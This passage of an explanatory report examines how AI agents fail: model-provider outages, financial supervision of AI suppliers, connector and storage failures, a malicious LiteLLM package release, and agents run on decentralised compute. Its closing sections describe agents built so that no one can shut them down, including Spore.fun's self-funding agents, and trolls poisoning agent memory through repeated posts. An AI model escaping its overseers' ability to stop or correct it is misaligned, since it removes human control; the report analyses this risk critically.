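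The retailer can find out some of this itself. A public DNS lookup often reveals which content delivery network stands in front of an API. The retailer can also send a small test request to both providers every minute and record when both fail. This won't reveal the cause, and joint failures may be too rare to produce a useful figure within a year, but the record will at least cover the exact services the agent uses.

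The retailer has to get other facts from the provider. It should ask which cloud regions and outside sites serve its chosen model, whether losing the largest site would stop the model or slow it, and whether the provider will give notice before adding a site that a competitor owns. Providers have some legitimate reasons to refuse. A public list of sites would help an attacker, and a provider that moves work between data centres from hour to hour may have no fixed answer. Providers could still disclose more to customers in confidence, or say, without giving a location, whether two named services share a site.

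Buying access to the same model through another provider may also help. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported no outages on 3 September, so Claude may have remained available through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud while Anthropic's API was returning errors. These services are not guaranteed to run on separate machines, so this is another question for the seller.

### What financial supervisors can demand

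Banks face the same problem with higher stakes, and financial supervisors have more power to get answers than a retailer does. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, assess whether they depend too heavily on any one supplier, and have exit plans for services that support critical functions. The registers let supervisors see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single bank can see on its own.

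The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use this information to designate critical suppliers. They consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. An overseer can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes, including to its use of subcontractors. A supplier that withholds information may have to pay up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The overseer can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation but can publicise a refusal, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service.

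The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. It named 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It didn't include Cloudflare or any company whose main business is developing models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. All three cloud companies sell access to models through APIs, so by some definitions the list did include model providers. The authorities must update the list every year, so a bank should check the current edition.

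The UK's regime is similar, but the Treasury designates the suppliers. It can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules from the Bank of England and the two financial regulators, in force since January 2025, a designated supplier must map the resources and subcontractors behind its services, test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any suppliers and urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies that finance depends on most.

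The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators across the major economies but can't designate suppliers or fine them. Its 2024 report on AI listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the technology's main risks to financial stability. A second report, in October 2025, examined how authorities could monitor that dependence, using the supply chain for generative AI as a case study. It found that many authorities were at an early stage of this monitoring and lacked comparable data. Supervisors could collect some of that data by asking banks to record the model, the cloud and, where they know it, the site behind each important AI service.

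Designating a large model provider would let an overseer ask the questions that customers could not get answered in September. The overseer could inspect the agreement between Anthropic and SpaceXAI, find out how much of Claude's capacity depends on Memphis, and compare the answer with other providers' answers. It could also act before a failure, whereas a bank usually learns that providers share a site only after one, if at all.

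There are good arguments against designating a model provider as critical under DORA now. Many banks reach models through cloud companies that the EU already oversees, so a second layer of supervision might add cost without much new information. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents can often go a day without it, in which case the model doesn't support a critical function in DORA's sense. Designation could also favour the largest providers, which can more easily afford to comply. Banks might mistake it for a guarantee of reliability, even though inspectors could have examined Cloudflare for years without testing how its software handled an oversized file.

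The case for designation therefore depends on what banks use the models for, and is much stronger once agents approve payments or handle claims that staff can no longer process by hand in time. Until then, supervisors can get much of the benefit of designation by using their existing powers over the cloud companies and requiring banks to trace their model providers' main subcontractors. Supervisors who looked only at the cloud companies could easily miss a site like Memphis, because Anthropic rents it directly from a competitor.

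## Tools, stored data and software packages

Even with two model providers on separate clouds, the refund agent has six single points of failure, including its login service, mail connector and order database. A replacement model would depend on all six too. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for almost a day, and ChatGPT and Claude both had trouble with their connections to it.

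### How a connector works and fails

A connector translates between a model, which produces text, and a service that accepts requests in a fixed format. When a task begins, the harness gets a list of tools from the connector and includes their names, descriptions and required inputs in the text it sends to the model. If the model's output contains a call to one of these tools, the harness passes the call to the connector. The connector adds an access token, sends a request to the service's API and converts the response into text for the conversation history.

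The model therefore receives a failure only as text, or as the absence of text. When the invented refund agent looks for the email about the cracked kettle, the search can fail in several ways:

- The mail service returns an error, which the connector passes on.
- Nothing arrives within the time limit, so the harness writes its own message, such as "the tool timed out".
- The connector can't log in when the task starts, so the list of tools contains no mail tools. The model's output may then state that it has no access to email.
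- The service returns an empty list although messages are waiting, and the agent reports that nobody has asked for a refund.

The empty list is the most dangerous result, because it looks normal. The harness can compare it with the usual volume. A retailer that receives more than 600 requests a day should get an alert if a business hour passes without a request.

The MCP standard distinguishes a faulty request, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, from a failure to carry out a valid one. Passing the error text to the model helps if the model can correct the call, for instance by fixing a badly formatted date. The model can't fix an outage, such as a failed mail server, so the harness should use ordinary code to detect the outage and pause the task.

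Connectors can also fail in part. Pingoru's *Elevated errors affecting the Google Docs connector* (2026) says that on 18 November Anthropic reported errors when users edited documents through the connector, although reading still worked. A monitor that opened a document every minute would have missed the failure. If the refund agent's mail connector failed this way, the agent could read requests and pay refunds but not reply. Makhana Mornings' *Microsoft 365 connector failures expose AI’s shared dependencies* (2026) recommends testing whether a whole task can continue. For the refund agent, this test would include sending a message to an address the retailer owns.

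### Almost a day without email

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through front-door servers that many other Microsoft 365 services also use. In July 2026, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on these servers. The fix ran without trouble for more than three months, but it had a defect that could make machines with many processor cores freeze under heavy load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the fix on machines with fewer cores.

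Microsoft's final report, *Post Incident Report* (2026), blames the defect together with three conditions: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) onto the front-door servers, and the daily peak in North America. About 14% of the servers' capacity was out of service, which Microsoft first attributed to an unrelated fault and later to planned maintenance. When a server stopped responding, Microsoft's software sent its traffic to the others, which normally protects a service when a few machines fail. Here the other servers had the same defect, so the redirected traffic made them stop responding too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

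Restarted servers failed again as the waiting traffic reached them. Constantin (2026) adds in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes couldn't quickly reverse one made months earlier. Exchange Online also had no other route because, according to Microsoft, it can't switch away from these servers "for scale reasons".

The times in the table are in UTC. The Microsoft times come from Office Watch, 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The Anthropic times come from the company's notices, Hindustan Times and Minuto30's *ChatGPT y Claude también tropiezan con Microsoft*.

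| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Microsoft's software moves Teams traffic onto the servers that carry Exchange Online |
| 16:20 | The Microsoft outage begins |
| 17:52 | Anthropic reports errors in its Microsoft 365 connector |
| 18:29 (probably) | OpenAI reports errors in its Microsoft connectors |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Microsoft begins to reverse the July change |
| 09:58 | Anthropic reports login failures on Claude.ai and Claude Code |
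| 11:58 | Anthropic closes the login incident |
| 13:09 | Anthropic reports a wider problem, which includes the Claude API |
| 13:52 | Anthropic adds other connectors, including Claude Docs and Claude Sheets |
| 14:17 | Outlook on the web works normally again worldwide |
| 15:38 | Anthropic closes the wider incident |
| 15:40 | Anthropic reports that its Microsoft 365 connector is recovering, though some SharePoint searches still fail |
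| 16:10 | The Microsoft outage ends |

OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) gives the time as 1:29 p.m. without a time zone. US Eastern time is more likely than UTC because it fits the press reports from that afternoon, while 1:29 p.m. UTC would be almost three hours before the outage began.

For the invented retailer, the outage would have delayed about 660 refund requests. Switching from Claude to an OpenAI model wouldn't have let the agent reach the mailbox. Switching to another developer's connector, the substitute on the retailer's dependency map, probably wouldn't have either, because most users also couldn't reach their mailboxes through Microsoft's APIs, as 365Fanatic notes. Customers could still have sent requests through a form on the retailer's website that saved them in the retailer's own database. The retailer would have to maintain the form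 and tell customers about it by some means other than email.

A second model might have helped briefly at the end. If the mail connector had recovered when Outlook on the web did, at 14:17, an agent that used only Claude's API could have had trouble for another 81 minutes.

Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, so the agent would eventually have received its backlog. At the 10,000 input tokens per refund assumed earlier, clearing 660 requests in ten minutes would require 660,000 input tokens a minute, which might exceed the account's rate limit. The harness should release the backlog gradually and check for customers who wrote twice.

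### Which failures had a confirmed link

Anthropic confirmed that the Microsoft outage had affected its connector. Its first notice, *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026), gave no cause. The company then blamed an upstream provider, Reuters reported (Varghese, Mehraj and Kalia, *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands*, 2026). It later named Microsoft.

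OpenAI didn't name a cause. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Claude presentan problemas para conectarse con Microsoft 365* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft's status page, that the email outage affected both chatbots' connectors. That report, the timing and the Microsoft services involved make the link to OpenAI's connector very likely.

Nobody has confirmed a link between Microsoft's outage and Claude's two other failures on 13 November. Gulf News' *Claude AI hit by outage as users report login and access problems* notes that Anthropic reported the connector fault separately from its own incidents. Claude's wider failure began 71 minutes after Anthropic closed the login incident and affected several of the same products, so the two may be related, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. Newsbricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026) reports a Cloudflare storage fault on the same day but doesn't establish any connection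 to Claude.

The wider outage may not have affected customers who bought Claude through another cloud. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026) lists Anthropic's own API address among the affected services but not Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. This is weak evidence that Claude kept working there, because the cloud companies report on their services separately.

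### Logins for people and for programs

The first Claude incident on 13 November affected people more than agents. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) lists the console, where developers manage their accounts, as affected, but not the API. Programs usually authenticate to a model API with a key instead of a login page, so the refund agent could probably have continued. But its engineers might have been unable to open the console to revoke a stolen key, which is another reason to put an off switch in the gateway.

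A login can also depend on another company. On 14 November 2026, Anthropic reported that new users were having trouble signing up with Apple in Claude's iPhone app and told them to use Google or email instead. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 14 November 2026* (2026) gives a duration of 115 hours, but that period also includes unrelated errors in Claude's models. A service can easily offer new users another login, but existing users need to have set one up before the first one fails.

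Agents need access tokens for their tools too. Suppose the refund agent's token lasts 60 minutes. If the harness renews it at the last minute, even a brief failure of the login service can stop the agent. If the harness renews it after 30 minutes, the agent can keep working through at least 30 minutes of login failure. A connector that uses an employee's permissions can also lose access without any outage if that employee leaves. The retailer can avoid this by giving the agent its own account, but it then has to pay for the account and make somebody responsible for it.

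### What an agent stores

The refund agent stores five kinds of data, and losing access to them isn't the only way they can cause trouble.

| Data | Usual location | Unavailable | Out of date | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The harness's database or the model provider | The model receives no record of the case | The customer's latest message is missing | One wrong tool result affects every later step |
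| Task progress | The harness's database | A restarted harness can't establish which refunds it has paid | The agent pays a refund again | The agent closes a case without paying |
| Long-term memory | A database, files or the model provider | Agreements with returning customers are missing | The agent applies an old agreement | A false rule affects many later cases |
| Search index of refund rules and past cases | A search service or the retailer's server | The agent can't look up an unusual case | The agent finds last year's rules | Searches return irrelevant passages |
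| Credentials | A secrets store, which is a protected database for keys and passwords | Restarted servers can't log in | Services reject an old key | Services reject the key |

An agent's storage can fail while its code runs normally. On 19 November, Cloudflare reported errors in Durable Objects and D1, two of its storage services. According to Cloudflare's *Durable Objects and D1* (2026), customers' storage operations could fail or take longer, while programs that used neither service were unaffected. An agent that kept its task progress in D1 could have received a good answer from the model and then been unable to save it.

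When storage fails in the middle of a refund, the harness should stop before making the payment. If it can't record that it is about to pay, it can't reliably determine later whether it did. This makes the database a single point of failure for payments, but delaying a refund does less harm than paying it twice.

Corrupted long-term memory can keep causing errors. Suppose the agent wrongly stores the note "claims under $50 need no photograph" after one unusual case. The harness would include that note in later cases, even after the model is replaced. A backup helps only if it predates the mistake. The retailer should store each note with its date and the case it came from, keep several weeks of backups, and keep refund rules in a document that the agent can read but not change.

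### When the model provider holds the data

Some providers, including OpenAI, can store the conversation history on their own servers. The harness then sends only an identifier and the latest message with each call, which reduces traffic and the amount of code the customer has to write. But if OpenAI's API fails after the third step of a task, the retailer can't use that identifier to retrieve the history through Claude. Unless the harness has kept its own copy of every message and tool result, the retailer has no history to send to Claude.

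The harness should save each message as it arrives, because the exit plan's scheduled exports would lack the tasks in progress during an outage.

A provider can also run the whole agent. Anthropic does this with Claude Managed Agents, one of the services affected in the wider outage of 13 November, according to Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update*. This helps a small company because the provider maintains the harness. The invented retailer would no longer need its own gateway, servers or certificate, and its single points of failure would fall from eight to six: the login service, mail connector, order database, payments API, provider's service and provider's cloud.

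The retailer would also have six single points of failure if it ran its own harness with two model providers on separate clouds, but they would be easier to repair. The gateway and the certificate would replace the provider's service and cloud on the list. The retailer could bypass its gateway in ten minutes and replace the certificate in two hours. If Anthropic's service fails, the retailer can't repair it, and it can't send the work to another model until it has rebuilt the harness and recovered the stored data. A provider-run agent therefore suits work that can wait or that staff can do by hand.

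### Why a new embedding model needs a new index

An agent's search index often depends on a second kind of model, an embedding model, which is easy to leave off a dependency map. This model turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The index stores these lists. To search, the software uses the same model to turn the query into a list, then finds the stored lists closest to it.

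Two embedding models don't use the numbers in the same way. As a toy example with only two numbers per passage, suppose model A stores "cracked kettle" as (0.9, 0.1) and "late parcel" as (0.1, 0.9). It turns the query "broken kettle" into (0.8, 0.2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives each passage a score:

- cracked kettle: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- late parcel: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

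The search correctly finds the kettle. Model B might turn the same query into (0.2, 0.8). This reverses the scores against the old index, and the search returns the late parcel without any error. If model B produced lists of a different length, the search would fail and the retailer would notice.

Changing the embedding model means processing every stored passage again, which isn't necessary when changing only the model that decides refunds. Suppose the retailer has 200,000 past cases of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens and a limit of a million tokens a minute, rebuilding the index would cost $10 and take 100 minutes. Testing whether the new searches are good enough would probably take longer.

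The retailer can rebuild the index only if it has kept the original texts, because the numbers can't reliably be turned back into the passages. It also needs to finish before the provider retires the old embedding model, because the software uses that model for every new query. Keeping a second index ready, built with another provider's embedding model, would avoid the wait, but the retailer would have to update both indexes. The retailer could also use an open-weight embedding model, which is often small enough to run on an ordinary server.

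### One package in thousands of systems

Two companies can use different models, clouds and connectors and still run the same faulty code. Developers assemble programs from packages written by others, and each package may install more packages. A company can therefore depend on a package that none of its engineers chose. If the company's servers install the newest version automatically, an error or a malicious change can reach all of them within hours.

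LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets software reach many companies' models through one interface. It can serve as the gateway in a system like the refund agent, and a gateway normally holds a key for each model provider. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The versions contained code to steal credentials and install a backdoor, as Schaumann (2026) reported the next day in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a post to a public security mailing list. NHS Digital (2026) warned that installing either version could let the malicious code run even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

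The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner they used in their automated release process. A dependency map covering only the packages on the retailer's servers would have omitted Trivy.

Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, while NHS Digital gives almost three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. The longer figure is more plausible because, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), researchers at FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload.

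The difference between a 40-minute window and a three-hour one matters for estimating a company's exposure. A build system that installed the newest version once a day at a random time had about a 3% chance of doing so during the shorter window and a 12% chance during the longer one. With 20 independent installations a day, the chance of at least one falling within the window rises to 43% and 93%, respectively.

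The only figures for the total reach of the LiteLLM attack are uncertain. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts it at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, but the summary is AI-generated. An organisation's exposure also doesn't prove that the attackers took or used its keys.

The maintainers worked with PyPI to delete both versions by 16:00 that day and paused new releases. They checked the previous 20 versions by hand, and an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the results. They also published checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters a file. On 30 March they released version 1.83.0 through a rebuilt process with more isolation between stages (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). Users who needed a fix for an unrelated bug had to wait almost a week for a new version.

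The rebuilt process didn't prevent a second compromise. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers published another malicious version on 21 October and describes all earlier versions as safe.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to install fixed versions. The retailer records the exact version and checksum of every package, including those that other packages install, and its servers reject anything else. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and its packages, was not affected by the March compromise because it used fixed versions, according to the maintainers' summary reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026). In October, the malicious version reached the Docker registry as well, so a ready-made bundle does not protect a server that always downloads the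 newest one.

Keeping packages at fixed versions also delays useful updates. Somebody has to read security notices, test updates and install urgent ones by hand. The retailer could instead wait seven days before accepting an ordinary new version, which would have avoided the March compromise under either estimate of how long it lasted. It would need an exception for updates that repair a weakness attackers are already exploiting, and a person to decide when the exception applies.

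An internal copy of approved packages gives more protection. The retailer's servers install from the copy and can restart while the public registry is down. But the copy needs maintenance and backup, and it may still contain a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, so after an incident like the one in March, the retailer has to search the copy as well as its servers.

A company can also install fewer packages. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the package that the model developer Mistral provides for using its API. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's API and doesn't install that package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Someone has to write and maintain the code that replaces a package, and that code may contain mistakes. Replacing a package this way is reasonable for a few simple API calls but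 not for encryption or a database.

None of these measures limits what an attacker can do after getting in, so the retailer also needs to separate its credentials. The gateway should hold only the model keys, each with a spending limit, while a separate program holds the payments key and checks every refund against the order. A malicious gateway package could still expose customers' messages and both model providers' keys, but it would have no direct access to the payments key. This separation gives the retailer another program to keep running and more keys to renew. The retailer should also practise replacing both model keys at once, because a compromised gateway would force it to revoke the backup provider's key as well as the main provider's.

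## Decentralised compute and what stays central

Every safeguard described so far leaves the refund agent dependent on companies that can fail, raise their prices or refuse to serve it. Some developers try to do without such companies by keeping their agents' money and records on blockchains and running the agents on decentralised compute, computing power that many independent machine owners sell through a shared protocol. This can protect an agent against the loss of any one machine, but most of these agents still depend on several organisations that could interrupt them. People disagree about whether that is a weakness or a safeguard.

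### How the parts fit together

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a market in which machine owners list their hardware, prices and free capacity on a blockchain, a record that many computers hold copies of and update by common rules. Agents bid for computing time, and a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, assigns the work and handles the payment. Networks such as Akash and io.net already let anyone buy or sell GPU time (Hu and Rong, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, 2026).

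The payment needs no bank, because whoever holds an account's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in it. A program can hold a key as easily as a person can. But the blockchain doesn't run the model, because its computers all repeat each calculation to check one another. That is practical for a payment but not for the billions of operations needed for each word of a model's output. The model and the harness run on rented machines, while the blockchain holds the funds, the payment rules and a record of transactions.

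A stranger who owns the rented machine might copy the agent's private key or alter its code. The usual protection is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into. It proves which code it is running in a process called attestation:

1. The processor loads the agent's code into the protected area and computes its hash, a type of checksum.
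2. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The buyer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.
4. If both are correct, the buyer's software sends the agent its private key and other secrets.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates three properties that such systems can offer: confidentiality, integrity and availability. A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers the first two, so the machine's owner can't read or change the agent but can still shut it down. Blockchains offer integrity and usually good availability, but most don't keep data secret. Attestation confirms only which program is running, so an attested agent can still make mistakes such as refunding the wrong customer.

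Trusted execution environments (TEEs) offer weaker protection against somebody who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read data on its way to the memory chips and recover attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can forge attestations. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks of this kind from the threats their TEEs are meant to resist. That is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but on decentralised compute the untrusted party often has physical access to the machine.

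*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives to special hardware. One is a cryptographic proof that a calculation is correct, which requires much more computing than the calculation itself. The other is to accept a result unless somebody successfully disputes it during a challenge period, which would delay every refund.

Files go into distributed storage such as IPFS or Arweave, where a file's address is derived from its hash, so anyone who downloads the file can check that nobody has altered it. The address doesn't guarantee that the file still exists. On IPFS, a file disappears when the last computer holding a copy deletes it or goes offline.

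### One job on Phala's network

Phala rents out machines with trusted execution environments. Its developers used them for Spore.fun, an experiment launched in December 2024 in which agents had to earn money to pay for their own computing. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes the history of one such agent.

The agent's harness, an open-source program called ElizaOS, starts inside a TEE on one of Phala's machines. It creates a cryptocurrency token on the Solana blockchain through a service called Pump.fun, which people buy in the hope that the token's price will rise. To attract more buyers, the harness posts on X, using a login it generates inside the TEE so that no human holds the password. The agent's model also runs on Phala's machines, and the agent pays the rent from its own funds.

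If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the software creates a "child" with its own wallet, its own token and a randomly altered copy of the parent's settings. An agent that fails to reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, shuts down, and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

Phala advertises the result as "trustless execution", meaning that users needn't trust whoever operates the machine. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a partnership that lets developers run ElizaOS agents on the TEEs of another network, Oasis.

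A Spore.fun agent looks less independent than this suggests. It could run on many machines, but it can rent them from only one network, and it relies on one blockchain for its money and one platform for its audience. It also depends on strangers' willingness to buy a speculative token, and spare hardware can't replace that.

### Who could still interrupt the agent

The model is often the most centralised part of an agent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes the host's power to ban an account or retire the model as a kill switch. Some sellers don't require accounts. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) gives the example of Venice, which sells the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency. Venice has no account to ban, but it is still one company, and an agent that buys only from Venice stops working if Venice does.

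Dependence on chip makers is harder to see. NVIDIA's *Exploring the Case of Super Protocol with Self-Sovereign AI* presents a decentralised network built on NVIDIA's protected hardware. The network's machines may have many owners, but they all rely on one manufacturer, NVIDIA, to vouch for the chips.

The table lists nine parties that could interrupt an agent on decentralised compute. Few agents depend on all nine.

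| Party | What it could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | Ban the account, retire the model or suffer an outage | A developer told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents collapse without data feeds or API access |
| Host of the model's weights | Delete the files, so that a new machine can't download them | An inference; Hu and Rong note that copies of open-weight models spread beyond anyone's recall, which limits the effect |
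| Chip maker | Stop vouching for a type of chip, so that attestation fails | An inference from how attestation works; NVIDIA describes a network that relies on its chips |
| Company relaying blockchain requests | Fail, or refuse requests from some users | In March 2022 Infura, a large relay, cut off more users than it intended while applying sanctions |
| Storage gateway | Stop fetching files from distributed storage for ordinary web software | Cloudflare gave up its public IPFS gateway in 2024 and sent its users to another operator |
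| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the agent's balance | In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 of its digital dollars in accounts under US sanctions |
| Domain registrar | Suspend the web address where people find the agent | Hu and Rong name registrars among the parties that could curtail Spore.fun's agents |
| Social media platform | Limit or suspend the agent's account | X allows 2,400 posts a day and requires a phone number for developer access, Hu and Rong report |
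| Developer holding the keys | Stop the program or change it | Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch, according to Hu and Rong |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem it for ordinary money, usually a dollar per coin. This promise makes the coin practical for paying bills, but it also requires a company with a bank account, which courts and governments can reach.

The rows differ in how much an interruption would matter. Several companies relay blockchain requests, so losing one may delay an agent by only minutes. Losing the model stops the agent's loop. An agent with a frozen balance can keep running until its next rent payment, and one that loses its X account might run normally but have no audience.

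Decentralised compute would do little for the invented refund agent. Moving its harness to a decentralised network would protect it if its two servers failed together, but that was not its main problem. Running an open-weight model on the same network would end its dependence on the model provider and the provider's cloud, but the network would then be a single point of failure. Most of the agent's other single points of failure would remain. The retailer would also be processing customers' emails on strangers' machines, which it would have to justify under data-protection law.

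### What studies of deployed agents found

For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original Spore.fun agent published on X between January and April 2025. Of these, 946 were new posts and the rest were replies. They compared the posts with Solana transaction records and interviewed two of the project's core developers for an hour each. The study covers one unusual experiment in detail, and much of its explanation comes from the project's own developers.

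The agents paid for their own computing and reproduced as designed. Thirteen descendants appeared over four further generations of two, six, four and one. By 18 May 2025, less than five months after the launch, only the original agent was alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The known threats were mostly to the agents' income, which was at least as fragile as any server. Automated traders bought up new agents' tokens within moments of their launch and drove away ordinary buyers, and the market for such tokens also slumped.

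The agents' memory was another weak point. Each agent stored whatever people on X wrote to it, and trolls found they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it often enough. In another case, which a developer described in *Trustless Autonomy*, people mentioned a token so often that the agent wrote about it as its own. The TEE kept outsiders from changing the agent's files directly, but the agent changed them itself in response to messages.

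Accounts conflict on who can shut down a Spore.fun agent. According to *Spore in the Wild*, the developers could end any agent at will. The developer in *Trustless Autonomy* said that the server automatically stops running an agent whose market value has fallen for two weeks. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, write that not even the person who deploys an agent can terminate it alone. The first two accounts are probably more accurate, because they draw on interviews with developers and are more specific. This disagreement is a reason to ask for a demonstration whenever a seller claims that nobody can stop a system.

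*Trustless Autonomy* covers more projects. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people with experience of decentralised agents for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 conference on agents and the Ethereum blockchain. They recruited interviewees by contacting known developers and following referrals. Most interviewees build or invest in the technology, so the study is better evidence of their motives than of how well the agents work.

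The interviewees didn't agree on what counts as a decentralised agent. One had built an agent whose email and X accounts even its developer couldn't open. Another, a manager at a financial software company, said that neither the models nor the logic connecting them ran on a blockchain, and that the agents communicated on centralised platforms. Three participants said that people could deactivate an agent by withdrawing something it needs, such as an API. Yet the paper's comparison rates the risk from single points of failure as low for decentralised agents. That rating may be right for the ideal design, but it doesn't fit what these participants reported about agents in use.

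Public registries give only a rough idea of how many such agents are active. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard under which agents can register an identity and collect feedback from those who have dealt with them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined registrations on three blockchains and found that most never became active agents. The link to the agent's description was missing for 53% of registrations on Ethereum, 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. Because empty entries stay on the blockchain alongside useful ones, the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many are active.

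Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents had reached their final version. Developers often use draft standards, but they may have to change their software when a draft changes.

### Outages and ownership

During the AWS outage of October 2025, Ethereum kept adding new blocks of transactions, but some of the companies people use to reach it had trouble. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, told customers that many of them couldn't get access because of the outage. Infura also reported problems with its relays. An agent that could reach its money only through an affected relay couldn't have paid its bills, even though Ethereum itself was still working.

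Blockchains themselves can also fail. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have had repeated ones. Solana, where Spore.fun's agents keep their money, stopped for about five hours in February 2024 because of a software bug. The computers that maintain Solana belong to many different owners, but this did not prevent a common-cause failure, because most of them ran the same faulty code.

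The reliability of compute networks is harder to judge. According to *Trustless Autonomy*, io.net rewards machine owners for verifiable uptime, which gives them a reason to stay online but doesn't show how often buyers' jobs finish. Independent figures seem scarce. Allen and colleagues complain that the industry has mostly shown that decentralised training of large models is possible, without rigorously comparing its price with that of central providers. They also warn that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

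A buyer can ask how much of a network's capacity its largest owners control. Suppose a hypothetical network has one owner with 30% of the machines, one with 20%, and many with less than 5% each. Customers normally use 60% of the capacity, so the network can lose up to 40% before it has to turn work away. The two largest owners form a cut set because only half the capacity remains if both leave. The chance that one owner can stop a particular agent depends on where that agent's copies run. If an agent runs three copies on machines chosen at random, the largest owner will hold all three about 2.7% of the time. An owner with 60% of the machines would hold all three about 22% of the time.

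Concentration may be higher than the records show, because one company can register machines under several names and separate owners may rent space in the same building. The buyer needs to know who owns the machines and where they are, but a network that lets people join without identifying themselves may not have either piece of information.

### Whether anyone should be able to stop an agent

The advocates' strongest argument is that anyone with the power to stop a service can abuse it. A model provider can close an account by mistake, and a government can order a suspension without giving a reason, as it did with Claude Fable 5. The people interviewed for *Trustless Autonomy* were often more worried about insiders. If an agent alone holds the key to a fund, its founders can't quietly sell the assets and disappear. One participant imagined agents that pay out grants by published rules,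 and pointed out that an agent can keep following the policy as staff change.

Critics reply that protections against tampering also keep out people who could fix the agent. Language models make mistakes, and Spore.fun's agents absorbed false claims from strangers. If nobody can intervene, such an error can continue for as long as the agent has money. Hu and colleagues describe a governance dilemma in which people who stop trusting human operators have to trust the model's output instead.

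Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where nobody can identify a person responsible for the agent, from an incapacitation gap, where people know who is responsible but that person can't change or stop the agent. Their example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where money came from. The program kept running after a Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison.

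After the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, Circle froze its own coins in the listed accounts and Infura blocked requests to the service. The code was as available as before, but it was less useful to people who relied on those companies. An agent that needs to buy computing, call a model and reach customers would probably be more exposed to such pressure than a simple program that only moves money.

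*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sovereign agents as systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, and calls them a near-term possibility. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* distinguishes sovereign agents from rogue ones and predicts that some agents will be both. An agent can break its instructions while running on a company's own servers, where the company can switch it off, and an agent that nobody can switch off may still do what its maker intended. An agent that is both rogue and sovereign is the most dangerous, because it does harm and nobody can stop it.

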